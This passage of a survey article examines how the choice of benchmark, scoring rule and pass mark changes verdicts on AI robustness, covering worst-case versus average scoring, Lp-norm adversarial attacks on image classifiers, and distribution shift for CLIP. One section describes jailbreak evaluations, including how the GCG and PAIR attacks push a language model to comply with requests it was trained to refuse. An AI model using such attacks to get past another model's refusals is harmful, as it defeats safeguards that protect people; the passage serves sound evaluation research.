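# How the choice of benchmark and criterion changes verdicts on the robustness of AI models

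## What a claim of robustness says, and the choices behind it

An AI model's robustness is how well it keeps behaving correctly or safely under a stated set of changes to its input or conditions of use. An image classifier, which assigns labels such as "dog" or "truck" to pictures, may have to cope with fog, blur or a few altered pixels. A chatbot may face typing errors, or a user who words a request to get instructions it normally refuses to give. Researchers measure robustness with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a scoring rule. They use the scores to reach a verdict, such as that a model is robust or that one model is safer than another.

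A verdict on a model's robustness depends partly on the test items, the changes the model is tested under, and the criterion (the rule that turns an output into a success or a failure). People choose all three, and a different choice can lead to a different verdict on the same model.

### Robustness as a relation

"This model is robust" is an unfinished sentence, in the way that "Leeds is north" is unfinished. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, a paper in the philosophy of machine learning, finish it with four terms. The target is whatever should stay stable, most often the model's performance in use. The modifier is whatever changes, such as the kind of picture that reaches the model. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move before the model stops counting as robust. In symbols, slightly simplified, the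 model is robust if

$$d(T, T_m) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } m \in D$$

where $T$ is the target in its normal state, $T_m$ is the target after someone sets the modifier to $m$, $d$ is the distance between the two, $D$ is the domain and $\alpha$ is the tolerance.

The right choice for each part of a robustness claim depends on what the model is used for. Freiesleben and Grote point out that someone building a self-driving car has to worry about deliberate attacks, while an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus may not. They would also allow much less tolerance for a model that supports clinical decisions than for one that detects emails from fraudulent academic publishers.

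Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Vagueness*, divide a claim of robustness into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what". Even the "of what" has no default answer. In a video filter for children, they note, it is better to block some acceptable videos than to show a harmful one. So a disturbance that makes the filter block more cartoons does little damage, while one that lets violent clips through is serious, even if both cause the same number of additional errors. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) similarly warns engineers who test how a system responds to small perturbations that the result depends on what they count as "small" and as a "perturbation", and that people have to decide both.

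### Average-case and worst-case scoring

A perturbation is a change that an evaluator makes to an input in order to test a model. Suppose the evaluator has $n$ test items and applies $P$ perturbations to each. Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the model answers item $i$ correctly under perturbation $j$, and 0 if it does not. Average-case accuracy is the mean over all items and all perturbations:

$$A_{\text{average}} = \frac{1}{nP}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{P} s_{ij}$$

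For worst-case accuracy, which researchers usually call robust accuracy, an item counts only if the model survives every allowed perturbation of it:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\, s_{ij}$$

The two can be far apart, as an invented example shows. Two models are tested on ten images with five perturbations each, so each model gives 50 answers. Model A fails exactly one perturbation of every image. Model B fails all five perturbations of four images and no perturbations of the other six.

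| Invented example | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 50 | 40 | 30 |
| Average-case accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Images that survive all five perturbations | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Worst-case accuracy | 0% | 60% |

On the average, A wins by 20 points. On the worst case, B wins by 60. No output changed between the two rows.

The right formula depends on where the disturbances come from. The average suits disturbances that nobody aims at the model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) uses it for 15 types of image damage that occur in ordinary photographs, each at five levels of severity. Worst-case scoring is better when the model faces an attacker, who will look for a perturbation that works and use it every time. Model A would do well on a camera in bad weather but would fail against an attacker.

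Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a public leaderboard for image classifiers under deliberate attack, with main tables that report worst-case results. Finding the worst case requires a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, what the attacker may change and what resources are available. Their attacker knows the classifier completely and, in the most familiar version, may shift each pixel value by at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, a limit chosen so that the correct label stays the same. This condition matters in any robustness test, because a model that answers "cat" has not failed if the perturbation has turned a dog into something that people would also call a cat. Croce and colleagues also repeat security researcher Nicholas Carlini's criticism that an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC, reported the average over several attacks instead of the worst.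 Averaging makes a defence look stronger than it is, since an attacker needs only one attack that works.

An evaluator can try every perturbation when there are only five per image, but not when every pixel can shift by any small amount, and computing the exact robust accuracy is then generally intractable. Evaluators therefore run an attack, which is a search for a damaging perturbation, and count the items for which it finds none. The resulting score is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better search might find damaging perturbations that this one missed. In the invented example, suppose the evaluator tries just one randomly chosen perturbation per image. Model A's expected score is then 80%. With two perturbations it falls to 60%, level with B, and with three it falls to 40%, while B stays at 60% throughout. A weaker search therefore moves a worst-case score closer to the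 average over perturbations. To strengthen the search, RobustBench runs four different attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break.

### The evaluator's choices

All of this is harder for language models, because "at most 8 steps per pixel" has no accepted counterpart in text. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, treat a model as more robust if it is harder to make it break its developer's rules, but they concede that researchers have no agreed measure of difficulty. Researchers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack counts as a success. A higher ASR means a less robust model. Most of these attacks are jailbreaks, inputs meant to make a model comply with a request that its developer trained it to refuse. A judge decides whether an answer is harmful.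 The judge may be a person but is more often a keyword rule, a classifier or another language model.

Beyer and colleagues go through the whole procedure, from choosing prompts to judging answers, and list where evaluators differ. Their list covers all the choices below except the scoring formula and the pass mark.

1. Test items: one evaluator asks only for phishing emails and bomb recipes, another adds questions about drugs that are legal in some countries.
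2. Allowed changes: typing errors are in, rewording the question is out.
3. Attacker's effort: the search for a working prompt stops after 10 steps, or after 500.
4. Model settings: the chatbot runs with the standing instructions known as a system prompt, or without them.
5. Judge: a keyword rule counts every answer without "I'm sorry" as harmful, or a person reads the answers.
6. Way of combining results: the average over perturbations, or the worst case.
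7. Pass mark: a model is safe enough with an ASR under 5%, or only under 1%.

Seemingly minor choices in how a test is set up can change how robust a model appears. Beyer and colleagues tested this by running one attack, GCG, on one model, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with 100 harmful requests. GCG searches step by step for a string of characters that makes the model comply when the string is added after the request. The attack success rate was 77% with the conversation format that Meta recommends and 85% with the default format in a widely used software library. Storing the model's weights at lower numerical precision gave 71%, and leaving out the system prompt gave 47%. A researcher might use any of these set-ups in good faith.

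The gaps of six or eight points could be due to chance. The authors calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts give a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%, and 100 prompts give a wider one. A gap of thirty points is hard to explain by chance. A reader who saw only "47%" and "77%" in two different papers would probably conclude that one model was much safer, even though both figures describe the same model.

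The effort spent on an attack varies even more. Beyer and colleagues report that GCG, with its default settings, runs the model 256,000 times per request, whereas PAIR uses at most 60 complete responses from the target. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the request. They recommend fixing either the budget or the success rate before comparing attacks.

The choice of allowed changes can decide which model appears more robust. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions of six multiple-choice tests without changing the right answers, and recorded the largest drop in accuracy for each group of changes. When they padded the prompts with stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.9% on average and OpenAI's GPT-5 lost 0.8%. When they paraphrased the questions, Claude lost 0.4% and GPT-5 lost 5.7%. So GPT-5 is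 slightly more robust than Claude to padding and clearly less robust to paraphrase, at least with its reasoning set to the minimum, as Romanou and colleagues chose to run it.

### When two scores are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when a difference between two attack success rates supports a conclusion about safety. In their invented example, one jailbreak succeeds on 65% of requests and another on 40%. The first has the higher success rate in these particular tests, but saying that it is more effective is a claim about requests nobody has tried yet, and that claim needs two further conditions.

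Chouldechova and colleagues call the first condition conceptual coherence, which means that the two numbers must estimate the same kind of quantity. In their medical analogy, researchers report that more patients were alive after two years on a new treatment than after three years on the standard one. Nobody would accept this as evidence for the new treatment, since patients on any treatment have had less time to die after two years. A larger trial would narrow the uncertainty around each figure, but the figures would still measure survival over different periods. No competent medical study would make this mistake, but Chouldechova and colleagues often find it in jailbreak research, for instance when one rate is based on a single attempt per request and the other on hundreds. Comparing the invented model A's average of 80% with model B's worst case of 60% would be the same mistake, even though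 both numbers are accurate.

Their second condition, measurement validity, requires each number to measure what it is said to measure. A judge that makes more errors on one model's answers than on another's violates this condition, and so do bad test items. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier jailbreak study and found among them a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it is harmless but raises a model's ASR. Of the ten prompts in the study's category of forbidden political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. The earlier study had reported that jailbreaks in this category succeeded over 80% of the time on two OpenAI models, and had presented this as a failure to enforce the policy.

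A precise measurement can still measure the wrong thing. One could, they remark, define an unsafe answer as any answer that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure it perfectly. They therefore want evaluators to write down, before any testing, what counts as success, which population of requests the test items represent, and what the attacker may do. They limit this argument, because much attack testing aims only to find out whether a failure is possible, and one good example is enough to show that, without a rate or a comparison.

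### Level, order and verdict

Changing the benchmark or criterion can affect models' scores, their ranking, or a pass-or-fail verdict. These do not always change together, but people often treat evidence about one as evidence about another.

Accuracy levels change easily when prompts are rephrased. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that changes in wording cut accuracy on MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, by an average of 7.72 points across 23 language models, while changes in sentence structure cut it by 1.64. The size of the change also varies between models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares each model's best and worst accuracy over several versions of the same prompts. On a test that asks models to classify sentences as positive or negative, the gap was 8 points for Phi-4-mini and 50 points for Mistral-7B, although Mistral-7B is nearly twice the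 size.

For the order of models, the usual measure of agreement between two rankings is Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of models. Let $C$ be the number of pairs that stand in the same order in both rankings and $D$ the number that stand in opposite order. With $n$ models and no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Tau is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. A list of six models has 15 pairs, and swapping two neighbours reverses one of them, so tau becomes (14 − 1)/15, or about 0.87.

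That calculation helps reconcile two findings that seem to clash. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had a language model write five paraphrases of each of some 53,000 questions and put them to 34 models. Scores fell significantly, but the ranking stayed relatively stable. Romanou and colleagues found that a single perturbation alters the ranking of models in 63% of cases. However, a swap between two neighbours is enough to alter a ranking, and it leaves tau high. *Benchmark^2* (2026) counts an average tau above 0.7 as high stability. The models Lunardi and colleagues tested also had widely spread original scores, from 87% correct down to 24%, which is about what guessing achieves with four options. Paraphrasing is unlikely to move a model past another that scores so differently, but it can easily reorder the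 top three of a leaderboard, which is usually the part people care about.

Sometimes benchmarks disagree about the order of many models, not just neighbours in the ranking. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) compares two cybersecurity benchmarks that both test how well models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities. For the same ten models, tau between the two rankings was 0.29. Ignoring ties, about 16 of the 45 pairs of models swap order between the two benchmarks. The benchmarks also differ in how they extract an answer from the model's text and how they score it. These differences may be the cause, but the comparison does not isolate their effect.

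A verdict adds a pass mark to the score, so changing the rule for passing can change the verdict even when the models' results stay the same. If the rule for the invented models is "at least 70% on average", A passes and B fails. Under "at least 50% in the worst case", B passes and A fails, and under "at least 85% on average" both fail. It also matters whether the mark applies to the score or to the drop. If the largest drop allowed under perturbation is five points, a model that falls from 95% to 85% fails and one that falls from 60% to 58% passes, though most buyers would prefer the first.

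Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of robustness but, as Tamponi and colleagues observe, specifies no metrics or thresholds. According to the Act itself, the benchmarks and measuring methods are still missing. Detailed technical standards are supposed to fill the gap, but Tamponi and colleagues doubt that the planned ones will be specific enough. If they are right, a company selling a high-risk system will have to decide for itself which changes to test and what score is good enough.

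## Image classifiers that resist one kind of change and fail under another

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained an image classifier that labelled 71% of test images correctly when an attacker could shift every colour value slightly. The same classifier labelled 16% correctly when the attacker could instead change a few values a lot. Both changes count as "small", but by different measures, and a model can be robust by one measure and fail by another.

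### Three limits on the size of a change

A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. CIFAR-10, a widely used test set with ten categories such as frogs and trucks, has this format. Suppose each number runs from 0 to 1, so that one step on the usual scale of 255 equals 1/255, and let $\delta_i$ be the change an attacker makes to number $i$. Researchers mostly measure the total change in one of three ways:

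$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2} \qquad \|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|$$

L-infinity, or L∞, is the largest change to any single value in the image. L2 is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images, and L1 is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, give 8/255 for L∞ and 0.5 for L2 as common limits on CIFAR images. For L1, Tramèr and Boneh use 2000/255, or about 7.84.

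An attacker who shifts all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 stays within the L∞ limit. The L2 size of that change is $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$, more than three times the L2 limit of 0.5, so the L2 test excludes the resulting picture. An attacker under the L2 limit can instead change a single value by 0.5, which is about 16 times 8/255, so the L∞ test excludes that picture. Neither set of allowed pictures contains the other, and the L1 set differs from both.

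| Limit | Steps per value if the attacker changes all 3,072 equally | Most steps for a single value |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ of 8/255 | 8 | 8 |
| L2 of 0.5 | 2.3 | 127.5 |
| L1 of 2000/255 | 0.65 | 255 (the full range) |

The L∞ limit suits faint noise over the whole picture, while the L1 limit suits a few conspicuous specks because it lets an attacker change seven values from one end of the scale to the other.

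### Why resisting one change can mean exposure to another

Tramèr and Boneh use an artificial task from earlier work to show that a classifier sometimes has to choose between differently shaped limits, which the difference in shape alone does not prove. Each example in the task has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ numerical features from which a classifier has to guess the label.

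- The strong feature $x_0$ equals $y$ with probability $p_0$, and $-y$ otherwise.
- Each weak feature $x_1, \dots, x_d$ comes from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ and $\alpha$ is a constant.

For example, suppose there are 10,000 weak features, with $\alpha = 2$ and $p_0 = 0.95$, so that $\eta = 0.02$. For a positive example, each weak feature has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 1, so a single one is almost useless for predicting the label. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. One classifier could therefore use only the strong feature, while another could add up the weak ones.

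An attacker who can shift every feature by up to $2\eta$, here 0.04, hardly moves the strong feature but changes the mean of every weak feature from 0.02 to −0.02, so the average of their sum falls from 200 to −200. An attacker with an L1 budget of 2 can just turn the strong feature from +1 into −1. Spending that budget on the weak features instead would lower their sum by only 2, from an average of 200 to 198.

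| Invented example | No attack | L∞ attack of 0.04 | L1 attack of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads the strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| Classifier that adds up the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 97.6% |

Whether a feature is robust therefore depends on the kind of change. The strong feature resists L∞ changes because the attacker would have to change one number by a large amount. To alter the weak features, the attacker would have to change thousands of numbers, each of which uses up some of the L1 budget, so these features resist L1 changes.

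One might hope for a cleverer classifier that combines both sources of evidence and survives both attacks. The theorem rules this out. If $R_\infty(f)$ is the error rate of classifier $f$ under the worst L∞ change of size $2\eta$, and $R_1(f)$ its error rate under the worst L1 change of size 2, then for every $f$

$$\frac{R_\infty(f) + R_1(f)}{2} \ge \frac{1}{2}$$

A classifier that always answers +1, whatever the input, does just as well.

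In the proof, an L∞ attacker shifts the weak features of a positive example until they look negative, while an L1 attacker flips the strong feature of a negative example. Both attacks leave a positive strong feature and negative weak ones. The two altered examples have the same distribution, so the classifier cannot tell them apart, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Its accuracies against these two attacks therefore add up to exactly 100%, and the sum cannot be higher against the worst allowed changes. Tramèr and Boneh prove a slightly weaker version for L∞ changes paired with small rotations and shifts of the image.

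The result depends on allowing changes large enough to reverse the features completely. Tramèr and Boneh warn that such distributions are much simpler than real data, so the theorem need not mean that real classifiers must fail. They suspect that current classifiers are vulnerable because they learn superficial regularities that resemble the features in the artificial task. Experiments are needed to determine whether classifiers of real images must also give up resistance to one kind of change to resist another.

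### The trade-off in real images

Tramèr and Boneh used adversarial training, in which an attack alters the training images and the classifier learns to label the altered images correctly. They trained some CIFAR-10 classifiers against one kind of change and others against two, then attacked each on 1,000 test images. They set the L∞ limit at 4/255, half the usual limit.

| CIFAR-10 classifier | Unaltered images | L∞ attack | L1 attack | Worse of the two for each image |
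|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Training against L∞ | 92.0% | 71.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| Training against L1 | 90.8% | 53.4% | 66.2% | 53.1% |
| Training against both | 91.2% | 65.7% | 62.5% | 61.1% |

A different classifier ranks first in each of the four columns. An evaluator who used only L∞ would rank the L∞-trained classifier first, but it is the weakest of the three defended classifiers when the attacker can choose between L∞ and L1.

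The artificial task overstates how hard it is to resist both attacks on these images. No classifier can beat guessing against both attacks on that task, but on these images the jointly trained classifier reaches 61.1% accuracy, when guessing among ten categories would give 10%. Without any trade-off, it could have matched the better specialist on each attack and reached at most 66.2% against the worse of the two, so resisting both lowered accuracy by about five points. Training against L1 also gave considerable protection against L∞, while training against L∞ gave little against L1.

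MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, gave a more extreme result. The L∞-trained classifier scored 91.1% under L∞ attacks with a limit of 0.3, but 12.1% under L1 attacks and 11.3% under L2 attacks. The L2-trained classifier scored 71.8% under L2 and 0.4% under L∞. Tramèr and Boneh found the cause by inspecting the first layer of the L∞-trained network. The network had learned thresholds at about 0.3 and 0.7, so changing a pixel had little effect unless its value crossed one of them. Most MNIST pixels are fully black or fully white, and an attacker limited to changing each pixel by 0.3 cannot push a black one past the first threshold. With an L1 or L2 limit, the attacker can change a few pixels enough to push them well past it.

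That network had learned a defence that works well against changes within the limit used in its training but is of little use under other limits. Training on all three kinds of change raised accuracy against the worst of them only to 52.4%, partly because the attacks used in training missed many damaging changes.

Training against L∞ noise also gave little protection against rotations and shifts, and vice versa. On CIFAR-10, the L∞-trained classifier's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 8.7% when the attacker could choose for each image between L∞ noise and a rotation of up to 30 degrees combined with a shift of up to three pixels. A classifier trained only on such rotations and shifts scored 0% under L∞ noise. Training on both kinds of change brought accuracy against the worse of the two to 65.7%.

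Even that score overstates the classifier's robustness if an attacker can mix the two changes. Tramèr and Boneh split the total allowed change between them, for example using half the noise and half the movement, and accuracy dropped from 65.7% to 56.0%. On MNIST, the same mixture lowered it from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L∞ with L1 noise on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy by only three points. Passing a separate test for each kind of change is therefore weaker evidence of robustness to some mixtures than to others.

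Some of these conflicts may be avoidable. Tramèr and Boneh note that a rotated CIFAR-10 image has black areas at its edges, so a system could check for them and send each image to a classifier trained for that kind of change. This would give the best possible average over the two kinds of change, though not necessarily the best worst case. Their jointly trained classifier did not learn to do this, which suggests a weakness in the training method more than an unavoidable conflict between the two kinds of robustness.

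### Average and worst case over 180 attacks

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each, 180 attacks in all. The types included L∞, L1 and L2 noise, colour shifts, distortions that move pixels, and manipulated JPEG compression.

Raw accuracy would be hard to compare across attacks of such different difficulty. So for each attack $P$, Dai and colleagues divide a classifier's accuracy by that of a reference network which they trained against exactly that attack:

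$$r(P) = 100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy of the classifier under } P}{\text{accuracy of the reference network under } P}$$

A ratio of 100 means the classifier does as well as a specialist. One leaderboard ranks the classifiers by their average ratio over all attacks, and the other by their lowest ratio.

| Place | Ranked by average ratio | Score | Ranked by lowest ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
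| 1 | Trained on L∞, L2 and L1, with extra data | 67.76 | Trained on a perceptual distance, with a regularisation method | 3.30 |
| 2 | Trained on L2, with a million synthetic images | 65.44 | Trained on a perceptual distance | 3.04 |
| 3 | Trained on L∞, L2 and L1 | 63.54 | Trained without any attack, with a regularisation method | 2.47 |

A perceptual distance is a measure of change designed to match what people notice. The three best classifiers by lowest ratio rank fourth to sixth by average, in the upper middle of the table.

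The reversal is less useful to a buyer than it looks, because all 16 classifiers did worse than random guessing under their worst attack. The leader's ratio of 3.30 means that it got at most 3.3% of images right under at least one attack, when guessing would get 10%. The gaps between the leaders on the second leaderboard are under one point, and its main finding is that none of these defences was robust to every attack in the set. Dai and colleagues evaluated only CIFAR-10 models available by 2023, so the scores are out of date, but the mechanism behind the reversal does not depend on the date.

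The choice of attacks also affects advice about how to train. When Dai and colleagues trained networks for longer, the average ratio generally rose but the lowest ratio fell. The decline was entirely due to elastic distortions, which stretch parts of the image. For every other attack type, the lowest ratio rose as well. Without elastic distortions in the test, longer training would have appeared to help on both criteria.

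### Leaderboards by type of change

RobustBench has separate tables for L∞ perturbations, L2 perturbations and common corruptions such as noise, blur, fog and snow. When Croce and colleagues described it in 2021, the CIFAR-10 tables had 63 entries for L∞, 18 for L2 and 15 for corruptions. The best L∞ entry then had 66.56% robust accuracy and 92.23% accuracy on unaltered images.

For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the L∞ limit is 4/255. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) used the ImageNet leaderboard as it stood in February 2025. Two of its high-ranking models, Swin-L and ConvNeXt-L, correctly classified 62.3% and 60.1% of a sample of 1,000 images under RobustBench's standard attacks. RobustBench keeps accepting new entries, so none of these figures is necessarily the current record.

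A model's rank in one table does not carry over to another. The L∞ and L2 tables list worst-case results, while the corruption table lists averages. The type of attack also affects how hard a given object is to recognize. Croce and colleagues found that L∞ attacks hurt recognition of deer far more than L2 attacks did. They call robustness to small changes of this kind necessary but not sufficient, and warn that a good score on their benchmark does not guarantee safety in real use.

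The corruption score depends on which types of corruption are averaged. Siedel and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 categories. Adding random L∞ noise of up to 0.04 to the training images reduced its average error over 19 types of corruption from 51.33% to 47.69%. But four of the 19 types are themselves forms of noise, and over the other 15, which include blur and bad weather, the error rose from 46.19% to 47.04%. This rise of less than one point proves little on its own, but the improvement in the overall average came entirely from the four noise types.

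Another of their training recipes improves corruption robustness whether or not noise corruptions are counted. It picks at random from L∞ noise, L2 noise and a third type that sets some values to their extremes. The error fell to 39.31% over all 19 corruption types and to 41.75% over the 15 that are not noise, but the error on unaltered images rose by 2.8 percentage points.

### A correlation that depends on the choice of models

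*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) examined whether classifiers that resist adversarial attacks also tend to resist image corruptions, in which case one leaderboard might serve as a rough guide to the other. The study tested 326 ImageNet classifiers with two standard L∞ attacks at 8/255 and with the usual corrupted images. Each robustness score is the accuracy on attacked or corrupted images divided by the accuracy on unaltered images, so a classifier that falls from 80% to 40% scores 0.5.

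Liu and colleagues had earlier reported that the two kinds of robustness rise together. Hesse and colleagues found the same in a similar, smaller pool of models, with a correlation of 0.65 on a scale from −1 to 1. But across all 326 models, they found no significant correlation (p = 0.84). If there were no real correlation, chance would produce one at least as strong as they observed 84% of the time.

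The two results are compatible because the larger pool includes groups of models that follow different patterns. The smaller pool was mostly well-known architectures, from the VGG networks of 2015 to ConvNeXt of 2022. A plausible explanation for the 0.65 is that newer designs and larger training sets improve most things at once, so any two measures of quality tend to rise together in a pool that runs from old, weak models to new, strong ones.

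The full pool includes many models whose training improved one kind of robustness and damaged the other. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 ordinary classifiers with counterparts trained with a recipe called A1, which makes 600 passes through the data. On average, A1 raised the adversarial score from 0.12 to 0.47 and lowered the corruption score from 0.50 to 0.06. The drop in the corruption score is so steep that it should be checked independently, and the adversarial gain nearly disappears under RobustBench's stronger attacks. Training on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled images had a milder effect in the same direction, raising the adversarial score from 0.13 to 0.20 and lowering the corruption score from 0.58 to 0.45.

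The relation between resisting attacks and resisting corruptions also depends on the type of network. Among convolutional networks, which scan a picture with small filters, models that resisted attacks better tended to resist corruptions worse, while the two rose together among Transformers, which relate patches from all over the picture to one another. The negative relation also disappeared among convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection of pictures. Opposite trends like these can cancel out when the models are analyzed together.

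Hesse and colleagues consider the larger pool a better basis for general statements, but caution that such statements may not hold within every group of models. The pool is also not necessarily representative, because it consists of models that happened to be publicly available. A pool with fewer A1 models might have given a different result. Someone choosing between two Transformers would learn more from the correlation among Transformers than from the correlation across all 326 models.

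The scoring rule can also matter. Croce and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench with higher robust accuracy tended to be more accurate on corrupted images. They used accuracy without dividing it by accuracy on unaltered images, so a classifier that is better overall scores higher on both measures.

### Robust classifiers and human judgement

The limits on pixel changes are meant to preserve the correct label, but a classifier that keeps its answers steady within them may still categorise images differently from people. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier experiments that suggest some similarity, in which images designed to influence adversarially trained networks also influenced human judgements and activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. However, two systems can respond to some of the same features and still separate lions from golden retrievers differently.

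Reznik and colleagues took four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained against L∞ changes of 4/255. They paired the classifiers in all six possible ways and gave each member of a pair a different target category, such as "lion" for one and "golden retriever" for the other. A search procedure adjusted the input to an image generator until each classifier strongly favoured its own target. With eight categories and three images for each combination of classifiers and targets, this produced 1,008 pictures. Sixty people took part, and each picture was judged by ten of them, who chose between its two target categories.

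Each of the four classifiers agreed with people about half the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier, from 48.6% for ViT-B to 51.3% for ResNet-101. The majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures that all ten people put in the same category, agreeing with them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

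Average agreement across the four classifiers has to be 50% whatever people see, because the two classifiers in a pair always give opposite answers and every human choice therefore agrees with exactly one of them. Individual classifiers could still have scored far from 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who categorised as one of the classifiers did, that classifier reached 85.5% to 87.9%, but no classifier stood out in the real data.

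Stronger evidence of a general gap between classifiers and people comes from 17 other robust classifiers on the RobustBench list, none of which was used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while two participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among the 17, classifiers with higher accuracy under attack did not agree with people significantly more often. Of the original four, ResNet-101 had the lowest accuracy under RobustBench's attacks, at 42.2%, and Swin-L had the highest, at 62.3%. Yet on pictures designed to make other classifiers disagree, ResNet-101 agreed with people significantly more often than Swin-L did.

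These results are consistent with the L∞ scores. Adversarial training rewards a classifier for stable answers within 4/255 of a training photograph but does not directly constrain its answers further away, where the generated images may lie. Reznik and colleagues also selected those images to provoke disagreement, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday photographs. They tested only models trained for this one L∞ limit, and it remains open whether training for other kinds of robustness would bring classifiers closer to human judgement.

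## Whether CLIP is more robust than ImageNet models

A classifier can also fail on unaltered pictures if they differ enough from the pictures it learned from. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call such a difference a natural distribution shift, as opposed to the noise, blur and adversarial changes of the previous section. CLIP, an image model that OpenAI presented in 2021, seemed far more robust to natural shifts than earlier classifiers. Later work found that this verdict depends on which unshifted pictures serve as the baseline.

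### ImageNet, its replica and CLIP

ImageNet models are classifiers trained on the standard ImageNet collection of about 1.3 million photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set, ImageNet-V2, by repeating the procedure used for the first. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, gave online workers the original labelling instructions, and selected 10,000 images. Accuracy was still about 11 to 14 points lower on the new set. The best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older model, from 56.5% to 44.0%.

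The order of the models hardly changed, and their scores lay close to a straight line:

$$\text{accuracy on ImageNet-V2} \approx 1.11 \times \text{accuracy on ImageNet} - 20.2$$

Recht and colleagues think the new images are slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, the models scored almost exactly what they had originally, so a detail of how people select images can change scores by more than ten points.

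Four other test sets move further from ImageNet while keeping some or all of its categories:

- ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches.
- ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions of objects.
- ObjectNet shows objects from unusual angles and against random backgrounds.
- ImageNet-A contains photographs that one particular ImageNet model, a ResNet-50, got wrong.

CLIP learned from 400 million web images and their accompanying text instead of from category labels. Its image network and text network trained together to match each picture to its caption. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the best match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the model needs no labelled examples from the test's own training set.

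### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues use an example to show why accuracy on the shifted set alone is a poor measure of robustness. One model falls from 80% to 75% under a shift, and another falls from 90% to 76%. The second has higher shifted accuracy, but it loses 14 points while the first loses five. A generally better model will usually do better on shifted images too, so the researchers wanted to separate robustness from general accuracy.

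Their measure, effective robustness, is the accuracy a model has on the shifted set beyond what its accuracy on a reference set predicts:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\text{acc}_1$ is model $f$'s accuracy on the reference set, $\text{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted set, and $\beta$ the prediction. Taori and colleagues fitted $\beta$ to 78 standard ImageNet models, none of which had any special training for robustness. They first converted each accuracy $x$ to the logarithm of its odds, $\text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, and then fitted a straight line:

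$$\text{logit}(\beta(x)) = w \cdot \text{logit}(x) + b$$

The fit is almost perfect for ImageNet-V2. As a hypothetical example, if $w = 1$ and $b = -\ln 2$, the shift halves the odds of a correct answer. A model with 80% accuracy on the reference set has odds of 4 to 1, so the line predicts odds of 2 to 1 on the shifted set, or 66.7% accuracy. If the model gets 70% there, its effective robustness is 3.3 percentage points.

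A model can raise this score by getting worse. Take a model with exactly 80% and 66.7%, and replace half of its answers with random guesses among 1,000 categories. Its accuracies fall to about 40% and 33.3%. The line now predicts only 25%, so effective robustness rises from zero to 8.3 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in shifted accuracy that a robustness technique brings about:

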